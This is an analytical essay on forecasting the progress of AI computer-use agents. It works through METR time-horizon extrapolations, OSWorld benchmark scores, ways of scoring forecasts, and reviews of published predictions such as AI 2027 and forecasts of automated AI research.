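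### Changing the slope and the doubling time

The slope of 0.6 comes from software tasks, and nobody knows whether it suits computer use. The next table shows the forecast from Opus 4.8's scores under three slopes, with Operator's horizon recalculated for each.

| Slope | Horizon from OSWorld-Verified | Reaches 96 minutes | Horizon from OSWorld 2.0 | Reaches 96 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 46 minutes | September 2026 | 9 minutes | December 2027 |
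| 0.6 | 18 minutes | April 2027 | 20 minutes | March 2027 |
| 0.8 | 11 minutes | December 2027 | 30 minutes | December 2026 |

A lower slope makes the forecast date earlier if the forecaster starts from the benchmark with short tasks, and later if the forecaster starts from the one with long tasks. With a low slope, task length affects the score less, so a high score on short tasks implies that the agent can handle much longer ones, and a low score on long tasks implies that it would struggle even with fairly short ones.

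Two benchmarks allow a rough estimate of the slope, because only one slope makes their horizons equal. For Opus 4.8, that slope is 0.58. METR mentions this method but warns that benchmarks differ in more than task length. A direct estimate needs results for individual tasks, and getting these for OSWorld is at the top of METR's list of future experiments. Individual results for 67 systems on the 369 tasks in XLANG Lab's original OSWorld benchmark are now public, so someone could make the direct estimate.

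The doubling time matters about as much. This table uses METR's three software rates in place of the one calculated from Operator:

| Doubling time | From Opus 4.8 at 20 minutes | From Opus 5 at 39 minutes | From Opus 5 at 74 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | December 2026 | November 2026 | August 2026 |
| 131 days | March 2027 | January 2027 | September 2026 |
| 196 days | August 2027 | April 2027 | October 2026 |

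*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's revision, gives a reason to expect the slower rates. It puts current growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to developers rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of developers' computing budgets, spending on it can't keep growing faster than the budgets do. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

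### Does success fall with task length?

*OSWorld 2.0* reports success by human completion time, which allows a direct test of the formula. Two annotators estimated a range for each task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the researchers combined the midpoints. The table compares GPT-5.5's results with the formula's predictions for a horizon of 8.5 minutes and a slope of 0.6, using assumed typical lengths of 25, 65, 110, 150 and 240 minutes for the five groups. That horizon makes the predicted total number of successes equal the actual total, so only the pattern across the groups tests the formula.

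| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5, predicted | GPT-5.5, actual | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 28% | 24% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 15% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 10% | 17% | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 8% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

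The formula does well. It predicts about 7, 3, 2, 2 and 1 successes, and GPT-5.5 had 6, 4, 4, 1 and 0.

The researchers interpret the zeros in the last row as evidence that task length remains a hard limit for current agents. For any one model, a zero is weak evidence. If GPT-5.5 had a 5% chance of completing each of the 17 longest tasks, it would still fail all of them about 40% of the time. The failure of all four models on all 17 tasks is stronger evidence, but agents tend to fail the same tasks, so these results provide much less evidence than 68 independent attempts would.

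Success may still decline more steeply on the longest tasks than the formula implies. It hardly changes between the first group and the third, then drops. But the best models have only four to six successes per group, which is too few to distinguish that pattern from the formula's gradual decline.

### Short tasks that agents find hard

The researchers raise a second objection. They counted a task as easy for people if it takes them less than 30 minutes, and as hard for agents if the partial scores of five models averaged below 0.3. By these definitions, 44.4% of the tasks that are easy for people are hard for agents, and only 11.1% are easy for both. Among tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3% are hard for agents.

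One paper concludes that the time-horizon trends METR found in software apply only partially to computer use. Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but their success also depended on other things, such as whether something on the screen was moving.

The 44.4% figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The percentages imply that only 9 or 18 tasks were easy for people. Tasks of 20 or 25 minutes are also longer than the horizons of most of the models tested (about 3 minutes for MiniMax M3), so the formula itself predicts that these models will usually fail them.

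The kinds of tasks agents failed are better evidence. If two tasks both take a person 20 minutes, but one involves moving content or video and agents do much worse on it, length can't be the reason. A single horizon then averages over skills that may improve at different rates. A forecaster interested in video editing should calculate a separate horizon for it, although an estimate based on 30 multimedia tasks would be very uncertain.

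### Fitting an S-curve to the scores

A simpler method is to fit an S-shaped curve to the scores themselves, without converting them into task lengths. The curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it approaches a maximum. METR notes that Epoch AI and others have found such curves when plotting benchmark scores against time or computing power.

The two methods are more alike than they look. If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $D$ months, then after $m$ months the log-odds of success on tasks of length $t$ are

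$$\beta \log_2\frac{h_0}{t} + \frac{\beta}{D}\,m$$

If the horizon grows exponentially, the log-odds of success on tasks of a fixed length rise linearly with time, so the success rate follows an S-curve with a maximum of 100%. For a single benchmark of equally long tasks, extrapolating the horizon therefore gives the same forecast as fitting that S-curve directly. The horizon is useful because it lets forecasters apply the trend from earlier benchmarks to a new one. OSWorld 2.0 had no past scores to fit a curve to when it appeared, but a forecaster could place it on the existing trend by its task length.

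The equation also implies that progress from 20% to 80% takes the same time on every such benchmark, about 21 months with a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 4.6 months. Progress on OSWorld took about 20 months, from roughly August 2024 to April 2026, if one interpolates between its early scores. OSWorld 2.0 was at 20.6% in May 2026, so at that pace it would reach 80% in early 2028.

Fitting an S-curve requires choosing a maximum score, and the choice strongly affects the dates the curve predicts for high scores. Suppose that in October 2025 a forecaster had fitted a curve to two OSWorld scores for bare models, 12.2% in April 2024 and 62.9% in October 2025. The curve would reach 85% in June 2026 with a maximum of 100%, or in November 2026 with a maximum of 90% to allow for faulty tasks. The curve with the 100% maximum was very nearly right, since Anthropic reported 85.0% for Fable 5 in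 June 2026. Epoch AI had expected more than 85% by the end of 2025, when the best official score was 72.6%.

One could also fit an S-curve to the horizon instead of the score, on the theory that growth in horizons must eventually slow. METR rejects this because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. If growth were going to stop at a horizon of 1,000 minutes, it would have slowed by only 2% at 20 minutes, so small errors in the data would greatly change the estimated maximum.

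### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index addresses saturated benchmarks by merging scores from many benchmarks into one scale, estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. The time-horizon formula is the same kind of model, but it takes a task's difficulty to be the logarithm of its human completion time. The index doesn't need human times, and it can keep rising after any one benchmark is saturated.

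Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives Fable 5 a score of 161 in June 2026. Epoch AI's "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" reported a record of 174 for Fable 5.2. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI had put the earlier trend at about 14 points a year. If the scale stayed the same, Anthropic's models gained 13 points in five months, almost a year's progress at that rate.

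The index has two drawbacks for forecasting computer use. A model can gain points by improving at mathematics without getting better at using a mouse. Also, 174 points doesn't correspond to an amount of work, so the forecaster needs a second curve, with its own errors, to link the index to success on OSWorld 2.0. The index is more useful for checking whether AI progress in general is speeding up or slowing down.

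### Ceilings and repaired tasks

By the time Opus 5 was tested, OSWorld scores were so close to the benchmark's ceiling that they barely registered improvement. Wang and colleagues report that Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld, almost the same as Opus 4.8, so both models get a horizon of 18 minutes. On OSWorld 2.0, however, Opus 5's horizon is two to four times as long as Opus 4.8's.

One likely cause is that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks contain serious errors. Agents evidently pass some of these tasks, though, since the best score that Yutori lists is 90.2%. If 5% of tasks were impossible, Fable 5's score of 86.0% would mean that it passed 90.5% of the possible tasks (86.0 ÷ 95), and its horizon would be 38 minutes instead of 23.

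Small errors in a score also change the estimated horizon more near the top of the range. At a slope of 0.6, a rise from 83.5% to 84.5% lengthens the horizon by about 9%, while a rise from 95% to 96% lengthens it by about 31%. Forecasters should use scores from the middle of the range and move to a harder benchmark before scores on the old one approach the maximum.

That move introduces a different error, because a new or repaired benchmark may differ in more than length. Operator's 38% came from the original OSWorld and Opus 4.8's 83.5% from the repaired one. If Operator would have scored 45% on the repaired version, its horizon would have been 2.2 minutes, the doubling time 5.3 months, and the projected date for a 96-minute horizon June 2027 instead of April. Benchmarks also undergo small changes between major releases. According to Epoch AI, OSWorld's maintainers had updated about 10%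 of the task instructions after an earlier round of changes.

Putting a partial score into the formula would be a worse mistake than mixing releases, which Steel.dev calls the main trap in reading OSWorld 2.0 scores. Fable 5.1's partial score of 77.9% would give a horizon of almost 7 hours, while its success rate gives 65 minutes.

### From half the time to almost every time

An agent that fails half its tasks is seldom ready to work alone, but the formula can also give the task length for any other success rate. The last column below is based on the assumption that horizons at every success rate double every 4.6 months.

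| Required success rate | Task length, for an agent with a 96-minute horizon | Further wait until 96-minute tasks reach that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 minutes | None |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 11 months |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 23 months |
| 99% | About half a minute | 35 months |

Yu Su estimated that many unsupervised uses need a success rate of about 95%. If the horizon reaches 96 minutes in April 2027, agents would reach 95% success on 96-minute tasks around March 2029. The choice of success rate therefore changes the date more than any of the slopes or doubling times above.

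The lower rows are very uncertain. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success, and the two follow similar trends. It doesn't publish one for 99%, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

People also fall short of a 99% success rate. In METR's original study, human testers completed about half of the hour-long tasks they tried. Epoch AI points out that many failed for reasons that don't apply to AI. Some lacked the expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged others to give up early. For a company choosing between an agent and an employee, the employee's success rate on the task is a better standard than 99%.

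### The missing "ten-minute AGI"

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI asked why agents with a one-hour horizon had not automated jobs that take ten minutes. People still write emails, for example, even though most take less than an hour. An agent that could do anything a person does in ten minutes would be a "ten-minute AGI", since AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most of what people can.

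Time horizons depend on the subject. If researchers had measured them on chess, the computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. When the essay appeared, METR's software horizon was about an hour, but the best OSWorld score was 42.5% on tasks with a median human time of 112 seconds. Horizons also depend on the reliability required. Epoch AI estimated that requiring 99% success would cut the software horizon to less than a minute.

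Finally, the essay argues that real tasks are bundled together. Replying to an email about a project may require knowing what two people said over lunch. Answering a job offer depends on whether the recipient wants the job. A benchmark task comes with the necessary information or a way to find it. To give an agent the same context at work, a company might have to record conversations and decide who may see them, and improving the model would not do either of these things.

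OSWorld 2.0 partly addresses this argument, because its tasks hide facts in old messages and sometimes require the agent to ask a question. But its designers still put every fact somewhere the agent could reach.

METR reports that its human times come from skilled people who were new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and an experienced colleague might need much less time. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

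Benchmarks may overrepresent tasks on which models improve quickly. Tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on, and researchers tend to build benchmarks for skills they expect to improve soon. METR doesn't know how large the resulting gap between benchmarks and real work is, or whether the horizon on real work is shorter by a constant factor or grows more slowly.

The two possibilities lead to different forecasts. If the horizon for real work is ten times shorter than the benchmark horizon but doubles just as fast, every forecast date is 3.3 doublings, or about 15 months, later. If it starts equal to the benchmark horizon but doubles every 7 months instead of every 4.6, the delay is about 6 months for a 96-minute horizon, 11 months for an eight-hour one, and more for longer horizons. Measuring the same agents on real work at two dates at least a year apart would help to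 show which possibility is closer to the truth.

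## Asking people for forecasts and scoring them

Forecasters can also ask people for their judgement, but they first need a question that someone can resolve by looking up a number or running a test on an agreed date. "When will operating a computer stop being a bottleneck?" doesn't qualify, because two people could watch the same agent at work and disagree about whether operating the computer was still a bottleneck.

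### Four questions that someone could resolve

The easiest forecasts to check are about benchmark thresholds, such as whether any agent will complete 80% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks by the end of 2027. But reaching a threshold might not mean much for actual work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks that hundreds of experts helped to build. Models matched industry experts on it shortly after its release, yet AI's effects on the economy remained small. Epoch AI attributes this to the need for benchmarks to be quick to run and grade, which limits them to tidy tasks with a clear end.

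Forecasters can name a real job and ask when an agent will do it unaided. In one essay, an Epoch AI researcher chose one of their own chores, moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch AI's website. This takes the researcher about two hours, partly because footnotes don't carry over to Substack and tables have to go in as screenshots. In early 2026, Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy the article and began reading it one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser copied the main text but made up the footnotes. The researcher gave a 10% chance that an agent would do the whole job on its first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

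Forecasts about everyday jobs, such as organising a party, are much closer to what people want to know about, but scoring them depends on one person's standards and on someone running the test. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI could organise a child's birthday party for 20 or so guests, including the invitations, replies, food and budget, but only about 20% for a wedding with 100 guests. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), from August, reviews these forecasts with help from two AI models. The models' answers differed on whether an agent had probably already organised such a party without anyone publishing the fact. Cotra leaned towards no but marked the party as unclear, and AI was still far from being able to organise the wedding.

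An unclear result can have a large effect on a forecaster's record. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Cotra's 80% for the party scores 0.04 if it counts as done and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who had said 50% would score 0.25 either way.

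A company deciding whether to hand work over to an agent needs to see more than one success. It might ask when an agent will complete 95% of its two-hour office tasks, in no more time than an employee takes and at a lower cost. Testing this takes many attempts. An agent would need 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 95%, because an agent with exactly that rate would manage such a run just under 5% of the time. If it failed once, it would need 93 attempts in total. The right target also differs between jobs, and missing it doesn't show that the agent had trouble operating the computer, since it may have used the software correctly but misunderstood the accounts.

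The share of failures due to operation is the closest measure of a "bottleneck". In Dong and colleagues' audit of 150 failed runs, errors in carrying out actions accounted for 13.9% of the genuine failures. A forecasting question on whether this share is below 15% would therefore have resolved as yes on that sample, even though it contained only failed runs.

The share of failures caused by operation can also rise when operation improves. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks, 30 of them because of operation, and a later version fails 20, 12 of them because of operation. The share has risen from 50% to 60%, although operation now causes fewer than half as many failures. A cleaner test would have a person carry out every action the agent describes. If this raised the first version's success rate from 40% to 45%, operation would be a minor limit, and if it raised the rate to 80%, operation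 would be the main one.

Answering the four questions would not establish when agents will replace a worker. Epoch AI points out that once AI can do one part of a job, people spend their time on the remaining parts, which are hard to identify in advance. Forecasters who reduce a job to one task therefore tend to predict that AI will do the job sooner than it will.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest ran a forecasting survey between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people took part. One question was what the best performance on OSWorld would be by December 31, 2025. The table shows the results for that question and five others, which Epoch AI compiled. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

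| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% (at first 66.3%) | 85.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
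| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

The median forecaster expected a gain of 35.5 points on OSWorld, and the final gain was 48.1. On XLANG Lab's repaired version of the benchmark, the best official score passed 60% in August, more than four months early.

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but respondents still underestimated progress on computer use. Those who forecast high scores tended to see OSWorld as a set of engineering problems that more effort would solve, while those who forecast low scores thought it depended on understanding images, a weak point of language models. Epoch AI considers the argument about images overstated, because agents can do much of OSWorld without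 the graphical interface, which few people knew at the time.

If the forecasters were well calibrated, about 80% of their ranges should have contained the result. The 85.8% in the last column is close to that, but it is weak evidence of calibration because all 127 ranges were for the same number, which makes them closer to one test than to 127. The 81% across the five benchmarks is better evidence, though five results are still few. The OSWorld figure also probably predates the revision of the result, because Epoch AI's appendix still uses 66.3%. A range that ended at 70% could contain that result but not the revised one.

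The forecasting site Metaculus asked the same question in *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, and 12 people took part. Their latest estimate was 71.9%, much closer to the final result. Without knowing the date of that estimate, we can't treat it as evidence of greater skill, because forecasters on the site can update their answers and the best official score was already 69.9% by early October.

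### Why the result changed

The revision from 66.3% to 72.6% doubled the median forecaster's error, from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. The higher figure is Agent S3's best-of-ten score. Its single-attempt average was 66.0%, so allowing or excluding repeated attempts changes the score by about as much as the revision did.

For its question on SWE-bench Verified, AI Digest accepted only scores from a single attempt, so it rejected a 71.7% score from OpenAI's o3 that came from the best of five attempts. It reasoned that human engineers can't use the benchmark's hidden tests to pick the attempt that works. AI Digest's summary of the OSWorld question doesn't include a similar rule.

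Either result is defensible, but 66.3% is probably the better answer for forecasting what agents can do on a real machine. The other result relies on giving the agent ten fresh copies of the computer, while a user who asks it to email a customer has only one inbox and doesn't want ten emails sent. In that result's favour, Agent S3 chooses among its attempts by its own judgement, without seeing the hidden verifier, so AI Digest's reason for excluding repeated attempts doesn't apply.

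According to Epoch AI, the July 2025 repair, which came after the survey, also changed most of the tasks. It raised some agents' scores and lowered others, so no simple correction is possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 28% to about 36%, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%.

OSWorld 2.0 would cause even more trouble. If someone asked today for the "best performance" on it, at least four answers would be defensible:

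| Reading of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Highest score of any kind | 77.9%, a partial score for Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Highest success rate on any leaderboard | 44.3%, for Claude Opus 5 |
| Highest success rate on the August release, including modified tasks | 41.7%, for Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Highest success rate on the unmodified August release | 32.0%, for Muse Spark 1.3 |

A usable question would specify the success rate, the release of the tasks, one attempt per task, the step limit and whose results count. It would also need a rule in case XLANG Lab changes the tasks before the deadline. One possible wording is "What is the highest success rate that XLANG Lab will list by December 31, 2027 for release 2026.08.08 of OSWorld 2.0, with one attempt per task and at most 500 steps?" The question's author should name a second source at the start in case the lab stops updating its leaderboard.

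AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026. People who answer its benchmark questions should read the resolution rules before they look at the trend.

### Was *AI 2027* late by weeks or by months?

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published on April 3, 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman within three years. In the "mid 2025" chapter, companies advertise computer-using agents that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but the agents don't attract many users. According to the footnotes, agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, up from Operator's 38%, and the scenario's leading model would score 80% in early 2026.

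By mid-July 2025 the best score was 45.2%. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) argued that the first milestones might take twice as long as predicted. If everything else slipped by the same factor, self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 instead of 2027. A co-author of the scenario mostly agreed that the scores suggested slightly longer timelines, but explained that each number was for the end of its period, so "Mid 2025" meant the end of August. The scenario hadn't made this clear.

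*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reached a much more favourable verdict in October, that the predictions were late "by weeks, not months". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had come within a few points of the target on September 29, and Agent S3 with GPT-5 had reached 70% on October 3. Critics replied that a delay of a month or so is large for a forecast only five months ahead. What matters for the later chapters is the pace:

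$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the forecast allowed}}{\text{time it took}}$$

There are 150 days from April 3 to the end of August and 183 from April 3 to October 3, so the pace was 150 ÷ 183, or 82%. The result depends heavily on the deadline and on whether repeated attempts count. The last column below uses Agent S3's score of 66.0% with one attempt per task and assumes a mid-December date.

| Meaning of "mid 2025" | Pace, ten attempts allowed | Pace, one attempt |
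|---|---|---|
| July 1 | 49% | 35% |
| End of August | 82% | 59% |

The same scores can therefore support both sides of the argument. The comparison is also uncertain because the forecast was for the original OSWorld, while these scores come from OSWorld-Verified. One critic estimated that the best score on the original tasks was only about 56% in October. After learning that Operator had done worse on the repaired tasks, the critic withdrew the claim that progress was clearly slower.

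In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The 65% combines benchmarks with measures such as revenue and computing power, so it doesn't measure computer use alone. Because almost half of the 15 predictions were about computing power, the project averaged within categories first, whereas a simple average of all 15 gives 75%. The project judged the passage about personal assistants correct, including the part about agents failing to find many users.

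The forecast of 80% on OSWorld was more accurate than the forecast of 65%. By the co-author's rule, "early 2026" ended on April 30. Holo3 scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified that month, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% at the end of May. Holo3 is a model for computer use, while the scenario describes a general model, so on a strict reading the 80% score came about a month late. At half the predicted pace, it would not have come until the middle of 2027. The July 2025 argument for doubling the whole timeline was therefore wrong about OSWorld, because it extrapolated from a few slow months.

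One commenter on the July post expected faults in the benchmark to limit scores to around 70%. A year later, after the repairs, the best official score was 90.2%.

### Two forecasts about taxes

In 2025, two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. As Patel (2025) describes their forecast in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, a user would say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would search emails, Amazon orders and Slack messages, write to people for missing invoices, sort out the business expenses, ask about doubtful cases and submit the return. Bricken argued that office work in general is so valuable, and data on it so easy to collect, that companies would automate it within five years even if AI progress stalled.

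Patel doubted the 2026 date for three reasons:

- A model learning a two-hour task has to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and processing screenshots makes each attempt more expensive.
- Developers had no stock of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet.
- Even ideas that look simple take a long time to get working. It took OpenAI about two years to go from GPT-4 to o1, its first model trained to reason at length.

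Patel acknowledged that models might need less data than this suggests, since they may have learned a lot about interfaces from text. Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. Patel based this forecast on comparing computer use in 2025 to GPT-2, an early and unreliable language model, and on the four years it took to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

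With less than four weeks left in 2026, the Anthropic researchers' forecast will probably turn out wrong if "reliable" means a success rate close to 95%. The best success rate on OSWorld 2.0 is 44.3%, and the benchmark's expense-claim task is much smaller than a tax return. An agent may well complete someone's return this year with help or luck, so a question that required only one success could still resolve yes.

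The obstacles Patel described have slowed progress less than the essay suggested they might. The best OSWorld score rose from 45.2% to 90.2% in the year after the essay appeared, despite the shortage of recorded computer use. The 2028 forecast is about a much longer job, however, and it still looks reasonable. If that job is 40 hours of work, extending the time-horizon trends for computer use gives a 50% success rate between the end of 2027 and early 2029. Those trends come from tasks of a few hours at most, and a business owner would want a success rate above 50%.

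The two forecasts could also both have come true, because one was about a personal return and the other about a company's.

### A dead end, or a long slog

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a different kind of prediction in *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end* (2025). He gave Operator a photo of a shopping list and asked it to order the 16 items. It read a request for 5 bananas as 15, overlooked the Cheerios, and put only 13 of the items in the online cart. On a second attempt, it became confused after the shop logged it out. Filling the cart took more than 30 minutes and several interventions, while Lee did it alone in less than four minutes.

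Lee expected developers to fix these faults but predicted that such agents would still not take off, because using a website through an agent is clumsy and gives the customer no obvious benefit. Higher benchmark scores can't refute this prediction, because it is about what people want.

The complaint about speed has weakened, since GPT-6 Astra averages about 90 seconds on a sample of OSWorld's short tasks. The claim about demand held up through 2025. The AI Futures Project found that agents still had trouble attracting users that year. Lee's view also gets some support from GPT-5.5, which made substantial use of the mouse and menus in only 27% of its OSWorld 2.0 runs. This suggests that agents will often do a user's work in other ways. A fair test would be a question about use, such as what share of online grocery orders agents will place in 2028 by clicking through a shop's website.

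Yu Su, who offered Moravec's paradox as one explanation for agents' poor results, expected slow progress. Su recalled the Summer Vision Project of 1966, which gave MIT students one summer to write a program that described the objects in a picture. The problem took about five decades to solve. Su thought computer-use agents might likewise spend years partly working but unable to operate on their own.

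Su reasoned in part that much of the knowledge an agent needs is unwritten, such as which grocery brands a family likes or whose approval a purchase at work needs. Su doubted that a general agent could acquire such knowledge without continuing to learn on the job.

Su's historical comparison now looks too pessimistic for short tasks, because the best OSWorld score rose from 12% to 90% in 27 months. Unfamiliar software also hinders some models much less than Su expected. In OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on unusual Linux desktops than on ordinary ones. Su's argument about unwritten knowledge has held up better. OSWorld 2.0 puts every necessary fact where an agent can find it, and the best agents still fail more than half of the tasks.

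People can also reach opposite conclusions about the same agents because they apply different standards. In October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored above 60% on OSWorld-Verified, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that agents "can't do computer use". He was discussing whether anyone would hire an agent in place of an employee or intern (quoted in Willison, 2025). An agent that completes 60% of two-minute tasks falls far short of that standard.

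### Forecasts of automated AI research

The most closely watched AI forecasts in late 2026 are about AI research and have little to do with computer use. Much of that research is writing code and running experiments from a command line, so an agent could speed it up considerably without being good at using graphical interfaces.

The main milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecasts has been the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's model tied the milestone to METR's time horizons for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift, because nobody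 knows how long a time horizon the milestone requires.

Uplift is how much faster AI makes a company's engineers. The group extrapolates the gain in speed compared with working without AI, so one doubling takes engineers from 1.5 times their unaided speed (a gain of 0.5) to 2 times (a gain of 1.0). Of the three measures, only revenue could reflect progress in computer use, and only if that progress affects sales.

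The group's views changed sharply on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR considered 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

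All the authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The blogger thezvi also took METR's estimate seriously but was more cautious. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and warns that some people are overreacting. METR's wide range supports this caution, because AI's contribution would be much smaller if the true speed were 1.3 times the historical rate.

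These forecasts mostly address the operation of ordinary software by implication. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a system would have to use a computer well, so anyone who accepts those odds should think it at least as likely that computer use will no longer be a bottleneck by then. The reasoning is that automated researchers would quickly solve any remaining problems. In a 2025 reply to Patel's essay, a co-author of *AI 2027* had already treated superhuman coding and doing taxes from start to finish as roughly the same milestone, while admitting that this might be too rough.

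Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the two will arrive together. (SWE stands for software engineering.) Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, divides tasks into three groups according to how easily someone can check the result. The examples here apply its division to computer work:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent can check its own work cheaply | Rewriting a program so that it passes a large set of tests |
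| Developers can check the work in training, but the agent can't easily check it on the job | An OSWorld 2.0 expense claim, with checkpoints that only the verifier has |
| Checking is hard for everyone | A company's tax return, where an error may surface months later |

Agents do best in the first group because they can write tests, run them and keep correcting the program until it passes, so a bad decision seldom ruins the result. In March 2026, Redwood Research estimated that agents completed half of such software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the work needed no new ideas. That was about 20 times the task length METR had measured on its broader set. Redwood Research thinks the gap between the first and second groups is much larger than the gap between the second and third.

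A footnote limits the strongest results to tasks that need no vision or computer use. Multiplying Redwood Research's factor of 20 by METR's factor of 40 to 100 for visual computer use suggests that agents could handle easily checked programming jobs 800 to 2,000 times as long as those they could do by looking at a screen. The estimates come from different dates and methods, so only the rough size of their product is informative.

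Redwood Research also raised its probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. It did so before METR estimated Anthropic's speed, so the figure may be out of date. The distinction between tasks with and without verifiers doesn't depend on that figure. Developers can train agents against thousands of verifiers like those in OSWorld 2.0, which could push scores on that benchmark past 80%, but an agent doing Patel's taxes would still have no verifier to consult before submitting the return.
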